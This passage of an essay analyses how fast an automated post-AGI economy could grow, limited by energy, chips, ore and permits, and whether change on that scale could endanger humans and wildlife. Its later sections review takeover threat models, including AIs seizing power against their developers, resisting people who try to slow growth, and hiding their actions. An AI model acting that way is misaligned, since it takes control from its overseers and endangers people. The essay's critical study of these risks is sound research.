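Growth could eventually be faster than in the table. Factories without people don't need offices or payroll departments. In an economy that doubles every year, it makes little sense to build a machine that lasts 30 years if a cheaper one would do the same work for five. Older methods could also become useful again. A steel mill from 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each tonne of steel, which is an advantage when robots make labour cheap. Binder estimates that changes like these would give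 a doubling time of four to eight months without any new technology.

Purchase records are good evidence of what industries need, and using them is much better than extending a growth curve. But the resulting estimate is the highest speed the equipment allows. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that his work shows growth this fast is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, since permits, shortages and politics could keep growth well below the maximum.

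### Permits, chips, ore and politics

Forethought, the research group that published the interview, says yearly doubling holds even under heavy regulation. Yet Binder's estimate of four to eight months assumes that AI eliminates all the time companies spend on permits and other paperwork. A simple equation shows how much delays matter. If an economy could grow at rate r without delays, and everything it makes waits L years before anyone can use it, its growth rate g satisfies

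g = r × e^(−gL)

If r is 0.79, the doubling time is 0.9 years. It rises to 1.9 years if everything waits two years for permits, and to 2.9 years if everything waits five. Slow permits would therefore reduce growth a great deal, but even with the five-year wait it would be about 27 percent a year, nearly three times China's average during its long boom.

A government could also refuse a permit altogether. Binder replies that construction would then move to another state or country, and that any country that allowed it would soon become far richer than its neighbours. This is a strong argument against relying on one country's ban. It is weaker if several countries cooperate, because a permissive country would still need chip-making machines from abroad, and the few governments that control their export could block those exports.

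Readers of Binder's series raised chips as a more immediate obstacle, since chip plants are complex and their equipment can take a long time to arrive. Binder replied in the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion* that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build many more plants. But even a cheap part can hold up everything that depends on it. Binder accepted that his model of the transition might have missed a chip shortage because it groups chips into a larger industry, and said he had not studied this in detail. This is probably the most important gap in the analysis, especially for a population of machines that needs chips to think.

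Ore is less of a problem, because mining is only about 1 percent of US output and aluminium, which is far more abundant, can replace copper in most wiring. But copper does get harder to mine as ore quality falls. The ore that companies mine averaged about 2 percent copper in 1900 and averages 0.5 percent today, so a mine now has to process about four times as much rock for each tonne of copper. Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne. Below about 0.1 percent, most copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

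Oil would run short much sooner, because building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining reserves. An economy powered by solar or nuclear electricity instead would double about every 1.4 to 1.5 years if plants ran around the clock, not counting construction delays.

Another reader asked who would buy this output, since people can only want so many cars. Others replied that governments could keep expanding production to win an arms race or to remake the world according to an ideology. Binder notes that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is only three or four doublings, so ordinary wants might sustain rapid growth for a few years, but further growth would need another motive.

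### When AI would use as much energy as humanity

US data centres used 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to Scientific American. That is an average of about 21 gigawatts, and AI accounted for perhaps a quarter of it. AI's electricity use has grown quickly since then. Suppose it now averages 30 gigawatts worldwide.

A server with eight chips uses about 12 kilowatts, so 30 gigawatts could run 2.5 million servers, or 20 million chips. Binder estimates that one such server could do the thinking of about 130 workers, so all 2.5 million would be equivalent to around 325 million people. That figure assumes software that can match a person, and it relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be 100 times too high or too low.

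Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, including the energy lost in power stations and refineries. That is 667 times AI's assumed use, so AI would need about 9.4 doublings to match it. The time this takes depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Time for AI to reach 20 terawatts |
|---|---|
| 23 years (growth of 3 percent a year) | 220 years |
| 3 years | 28 years |
| 1 year | 9.4 years |
| 6 months | 4.7 years |
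| 10 days | 3 months |

The starting figure matters much less than the doubling time. If AI used only 15 gigawatts today, it would need one extra doubling. Comparing AI with the 12 terawatts that reach users would reduce the number of doublings to 8.6.

The last doublings would be far harder than the first. AI companies could go from 30 to 60 gigawatts by outbidding other users for power and equipment. But going from 10 to 20 terawatts would require adding the equivalent of half of humanity's present energy supply, within a single year if AI doubled yearly. Growth at that scale would require an automated industry of the kind Binder describes.

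Such an industry could also reach the target in less than nine years, because it would start with today's whole economy rather than just AI's 30 gigawatts. If people kept their present supply, the world would need to produce 40 terawatts, twice today's total. Binder's estimate for the United States suggests that this doubling could take about four years after full automation, if other countries expanded equally fast and AI received all the new energy. Before full automation, human builders would limit the speed of expansion, so the date of reaching the target depends heavily on when robots can replace them.

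### How far and how fast growth could go

Living things reproduce much faster than factories. The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, and some bacteria take about 20 minutes. The human population grew fastest in the 1960s, at a rate that would double it in 35 years. But a short doubling time doesn't mean growth will last. If a cell weighing a trillionth of a gram and its descendants kept doubling every two hours, they would outweigh the Earth in 11 days. Real cells run out of light, food or space long before that.

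Algae can grow so quickly partly because, unlike machines, they don't have to generate electricity, hold up large structures or move energy over long distances. The time an energy system takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it therefore limits how fast an economy can grow. For example, a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day needs ten days to replace that energy.

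Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a much lighter design, a thin plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and replace after one year. The film would take about ten days to generate the energy needed to make it, its batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. After including the factories and the delays between them, Binder estimates that the shortest doubling time for energy production is between ten days and a month.

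Parts of this design are unproven, including a battery catalyst that would have to last a year but has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests. Robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels, so they might also take longer to reproduce. Weekly or monthly doubling is best understood as a physical limit on growth, while the estimate of yearly doubling is based on existing machines.

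Sunlight limits the size of a solar-powered industry. At a sunny site, Binder's panels would deliver about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Supplying the 20 terawatts humanity uses would take about 500,000 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Spain. Covering all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, 300 times as much. AI would reach that limit about 17.6 doublings after starting at 30 gigawatts, eight more than it needs to match humanity's energy use. Growth would probably slow sooner, because people, farms and forests already occupy much of the land.

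Nuclear and fossil energy have a different limit, because nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. The Earth can get rid of this extra heat only by radiating it into space, which DSHR's Blog (2026) discusses as the "Kelvin limit" on data centres. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* calculates that if energy use keeps growing tenfold each century, in about 400 years it will exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If energy use doubled every year, the same growth would take about 13 years.

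Serious warming would begin much earlier. Using 2,000 terawatts of nuclear or fossil energy, 100 times humanity's current energy use, would add about 4 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would have roughly the same warming effect. Solar panels add less heat because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway, although dark panels on pale desert sand would still warm the area.

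Some materials would run short before sunlight did. Binder's design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, five times humanity's energy use. Factories could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and other kinds of panel might not need caesium. Tin would become scarce at around 1,000 terawatts. Covering all land with panels would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, more than five times current reserves, so an industry that large would have to find more copper or use other metals.

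## Whether change on this scale would endanger humans and other life

Covering all the world's land with solar panels could be fatal because it would leave nowhere to grow food. But AI could match humanity's effect on the Earth while covering much less land. Panels covering an area the size of Spain would supply as much energy as humanity uses, and robots could put them in deserts. Whether people and other species would suffer depends on what the machines build and whether anyone could stop them.

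### What turns a large change into a disaster

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step from a large effect to a permanent disaster needs its own evidence. The effect has to harm people, the harm has to spread, attempts to stop it have to fail, and the survivors have to be unable to recover. They also distinguish extinction from an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future. People could lose that influence without any disaster, by handing over more and more decisions to AI until they could not take them back.

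Change on this scale would lead to these outcomes only if the machines, or the people running them, had aims that conflicted with human survival or ignored it, and no one else could change their course. Butterick, in *Domination*, compares an indifferent AI to a tornado, which feels nothing about the houses it destroys. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives an example in which rapid growth causes severe climate change and people want to slow down, but an AI with different goals has taken control and resists.

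People have sometimes changed harmful practices in time. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists discovered the danger in 1973, and governments signed the agreement 14 years later. In 14 years, an industry that doubled every three years would grow about 25-fold, and one that doubled every year would grow about 16,000-fold. AI could help governments find solutions sooner, but they might still take years to agree on one. Fast growth could therefore be dangerous even if people never lost control of the machines.

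### The fragility argument

Critch and Krueger base their "human fragility argument" on the fact that humans can't survive without oxygen, liquid water and complex food, or outside narrow ranges of temperature, air pressure and radiation. But machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Prepotent AI would, by definition, change the whole Earth in ways that humans could not stop, and many such changes would make the planet unlivable if they continued for long enough. Critch and Krueger conclude that prepotent AI would probably be fatal unless people worked to make it safe.

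Each condition might be unlikely to fail, but people need all of them. If ten conditions each had a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one failed would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

The ten conditions probably wouldn't be independent, however. An AI that protected the air for people's sake would presumably protect the water too, while one that ignored people might ruin both. If all ten conditions always failed together, the chance would be only 10 percent.

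Some of the conditions people depend on are much harder to disrupt than others. Burning all known reserves of coal, oil and gas would use up less than 1 percent of the oxygen in the air, but it would warm the planet considerably. The food supply is probably the most vulnerable, because farms need land, water and a suitable climate at the same time.

Critch and Krueger argue that an arbitrary prepotent AI would probably be fatal if nobody had made it safe, just as an arbitrary planet would almost certainly be unlivable. This comparison is weak because developers choose what to train an AI to do and need a livable planet themselves, whereas nobody chose the conditions on Mars. AI would also start from a planet that already suits people, so the danger depends on how far it would move the Earth from its present state, and we can learn little about that from a planet picked at random. Critch and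 Krueger accept that the odds depend on how people develop AI, including how much effort they put into safety.

Critics raise a similar objection to instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give an AI reasons to seek the same things, such as power. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that the danger depends on how an AI chooses between possible plans, not only on which plans are possible. *Instrumental Convergence?* treats as fair the concern that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have some random goal, but sets it aside for the sake of argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) finds none of the leading defences of the idea strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity.

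These objections weaken the case for loss of control more than the case for rapid growth. Companies would want to expand a profitable machine industry whatever the machines wanted. But if AI has no strong tendency to seek power, it is harder to explain why the machines would resist when people tried to stop them.

Even so, careful design may offer less protection than it seems to. Engineers designed every car and power station, yet nobody chose to raise atmospheric carbon dioxide by half. Critch and Krueger describe how AI could become dangerous in a similar way. One group runs a powerful system that lacks a key ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that provides it. The system learns the algorithm and becomes prepotent, although neither group planned or tested the combination. This possibility is a better reason for concern than the comparison with planets, because it applies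 even when developers are trying to build something safe.

### What it would cost to spare people

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an imagined future in which machines kill nearly everyone, though no one intended it. Robots gain legal rights and become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. In more and more places, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they have too little money and too few votes to stop it, and most of them starve. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to prevent, not as a forecast.

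Solar panels could easily earn more than crops. A hectare of the light plastic panels that Binder describes would average 400 kilowatts. Even at one cent per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would be worth about $35,000 a year, before the cost of the panels, while the wheat from a hectare typically sells for around $1,000. But machines could use cheaper land first. Covering all the world's cropland would take about 30 times the panel area needed to match humanity's energy use, so the panel area would have to double roughly five more times after reaching that point. Governments can also protect farmland, as many already do, so the scenario depends mainly on people losing political power.

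If machines did hold all the power, human survival could depend on whether they cared about people at all. The AI researcher Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a completely indifferent AI would destroy life on Earth for its energy and materials. He points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that the remaining ones survive because people like them. In reply, Paul Christiano agrees that machines growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. But he guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay them by only about a month, so even a slight preference for human survival could be enough. He notes that humans would spend much more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year for all of humanity) on aims such as preserving the environment. Soares answers that giving an AI even a little concern for people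 would be almost as hard as making its aims fully compatible with theirs.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also concludes that sparing people would take few resources. It estimates that if AIs acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average, with about a 25 percent chance of extinction. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 of those 25 percentage points. These are very rough guesses, and they assume a takeover, though AI could change the Earth greatly without one.

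Machines could have much more to lose by sparing people if they were competing with each other. A month's delay would hardly matter to machines as a whole, but it could lose a war for one group of machines fighting another. Christiano considers such a conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

### What humans have done to other species

Freitas-Groff used humanity's effect on other species to estimate what AI smarter than humans might do to people. He first counted extinctions, using the half of large animal species that died out after humans arrived, a figure of 34 percent for large and medium-sized mammals, and a projection that 16 percent of all mammal species could disappear within a century. He also divided each figure by the number of great apes or primates to get an average per species.

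He also included mammals that people had introduced to islands, since these bring new abilities into an ecosystem, as AI might. Each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters had no measurable effect.

His second measure, the share of resources that one species takes from others, depends heavily on what counts as a resource. Humans use about half of all land, but humans and their domesticated animals make up only 4 percent of animal biomass and 0.016 percent of all biomass. He also counted the 69 percent average decline in monitored wildlife populations since 1970. That is a poor measure of the resources humans have taken, because an average of declines isn't the share of animals lost, and a population can shrink without humans taking the resources it used.

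Freitas-Groff then had to decide how much of this AI might do in its first 50 years. He gave equal weight to two possibilities. In one, AI changes the world as slowly as early humans did, so almost nothing happens in that time. In the other, it does as much computing as humans have done in their whole history and has a comparable effect. For resources, this choice simply halves the average, from 12 percent to 6. His results for 50 years are:

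| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of species driven to extinction | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Share of resources taken from other species | 6.0% | 0.014% |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, and very small numbers lower the geometric mean much more. For 10 percent and 0.1 percent, the arithmetic mean is about 5 percent and the geometric mean is about 1 percent. Freitas-Groff's estimates for resources range from 50 percent to less than one ten-billionth, so the two means differ by a factor of more than 400. The result reflects his choice of cases at least as much as it reflects facts about AI.

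AI that can invent technology resembles humans more than gorillas, which is a reason to use the figures for humans without dividing them. But the extinction of mammoths and other large animals is weak evidence about whether humans would go extinct. Most of those animals bred slowly, and none of them could negotiate or pass laws. There are eight billion people, and they live in almost every kind of habitat.

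Humans also protect other species, including many of little practical use to them. In 1987 only 27 California condors were left, and breeding programmes have since raised the number to more than 500. A dominant species therefore does not necessarily drive others to extinction, although the condors survived only because people decided to save them.

Freitas-Groff also compared AI with earlier inventions and defective products. Across all his comparisons, his average estimates of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 0.03 to 4 percent. On average, he estimated that it would control 16 to 26 percent of the resources that humans would otherwise have. Even though this method draws on some of the worst things humans have done to other animals, its results suggest that AI would be much more likely to take a large share of resources than to kill everyone. Freitas-Groff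 added that he believed all these probabilities were higher than he had calculated.

### What a machine-caused extinction would require

In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote in the magazine *Noema* that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting it or by changing its environment. None of these applied to AI at the time. People supplied its energy and chips, it could not physically hunt anyone, and its carbon emissions were tiny compared with those of construction and transport.

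Richards and colleagues argue that before an AI could regard people as a drain on resources, machines would have to run the mines, ships, power plants, chip factories and data centres without human help. Each step towards full automation would give people a chance to intervene. Until automation was complete, AI would depend on people as people depend on plants for oxygen, so Richards and colleagues think cooperation is more likely than competition.

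This is a good argument about AI that can only copy itself digitally. But machines that can physically reproduce without human help would already have the required automation. Being needed also gives only limited protection. People have always needed plants, yet they have roughly halved the mass of plants on Earth. Chances to intervene help only if people take them, which may be difficult when each step is profitable.

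Richards and colleagues also argue that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive, because less intelligent species have wiped out more intelligent ones. Their example is the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. The example also shows that living things can transform the environment without any aim, as cyanobacteria did when they raised oxygen levels some two billion years earlier.

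Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, examined whether AI could deliberately kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that people are so numerous and widespread that even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000, and the species could recover from a few thousand. People could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

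Vermeer concludes that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help it, hid what it was doing, and kept operating after society collapsed. He thinks none of his scenarios could happen by accident.

That is probably true of industry at its present size. Electrical equipment and factories now release about 9,000 tonnes a year of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the strongest greenhouse gases. If an industry a thousand times larger leaked it at the same rate for its size, it would release 300 million tonnes in about 33 years. This could happen unintentionally, but people would have decades to notice and switch to another gas. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that if humans lost control permanently, an AI could take as long as it needed to finish what it started.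 The danger from the leak therefore depends largely on whether people could still make the industry change.

### Other life, and a smaller human footprint

Keeping people alive wouldn't necessarily save other species. Redwood Research notes that an AI might keep humans in a shelter while it destroyed the rest of the living world, because it would have to give up more to preserve the Earth than to preserve people.

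The philosopher Émile Torres argues that advanced AI is fundamentally an environmental risk. Torres (2022) writes in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?* that the reasons for thinking superintelligent AI could kill all humans apply equally to every other creature. Torres sees unintended consequences as the main danger. For example, people once welcomed cars as a solution to the pollution from horses and did not foresee their effect on the climate. Torres called for a movement like the climate group Extinction Rebellion to protest against advanced AI.

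In one of Torres's examples, someone asks a superintelligent AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns the whole planet into a computer. When Alpöge proved the hypothesis with AI's help in November 2026, existing computers were enough. That AI was not superintelligent in Torres's sense, so the proof doesn't refute the argument, but it does show that a system can finish a very hard task without expanding endlessly. A company's aim of growing every year is more worrying in this respect, because no amount of growth completes it.

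Torres's environmental framing is more convincing than the example, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence. The total mass of wild land mammals has fallen by more than half since 1850, while people were fully in control. If people used AI to expand farms and mines, these losses could happen much faster. Other species can't object, and landowners often make money from the land those species need. A large change could therefore harm wildlife much more easily than it could threaten human survival.

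AI could also reduce the damage humans do. Critch and Krueger say it could speed up the development of clean energy, and Richards and colleagues expect it to help with climate research. Changes to farming may help even more, because farming takes up so much land. If AI-designed crops doubled harvests per hectare and people needed no more food than now, farmers could stop farming half the world's cropland. That would free about 8 million square kilometres, 16 times the area of solar panels needed to match humanity's energy use. Machines could then use as much energy as people do and still leave more room for wildlife than there is today.

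Better crops alone probably wouldn't turn much farmland back into forest and grassland. World cereal harvests have more than tripled since 1961, while the land growing them has expanded by less than a fifth. Higher yields have therefore kept a great deal of wild land from being farmed, but they haven't returned much farmland to nature. Cheaper food also lets people eat more meat, which takes more land to produce. Governments and landowners would have to stop farming land that could still make money.
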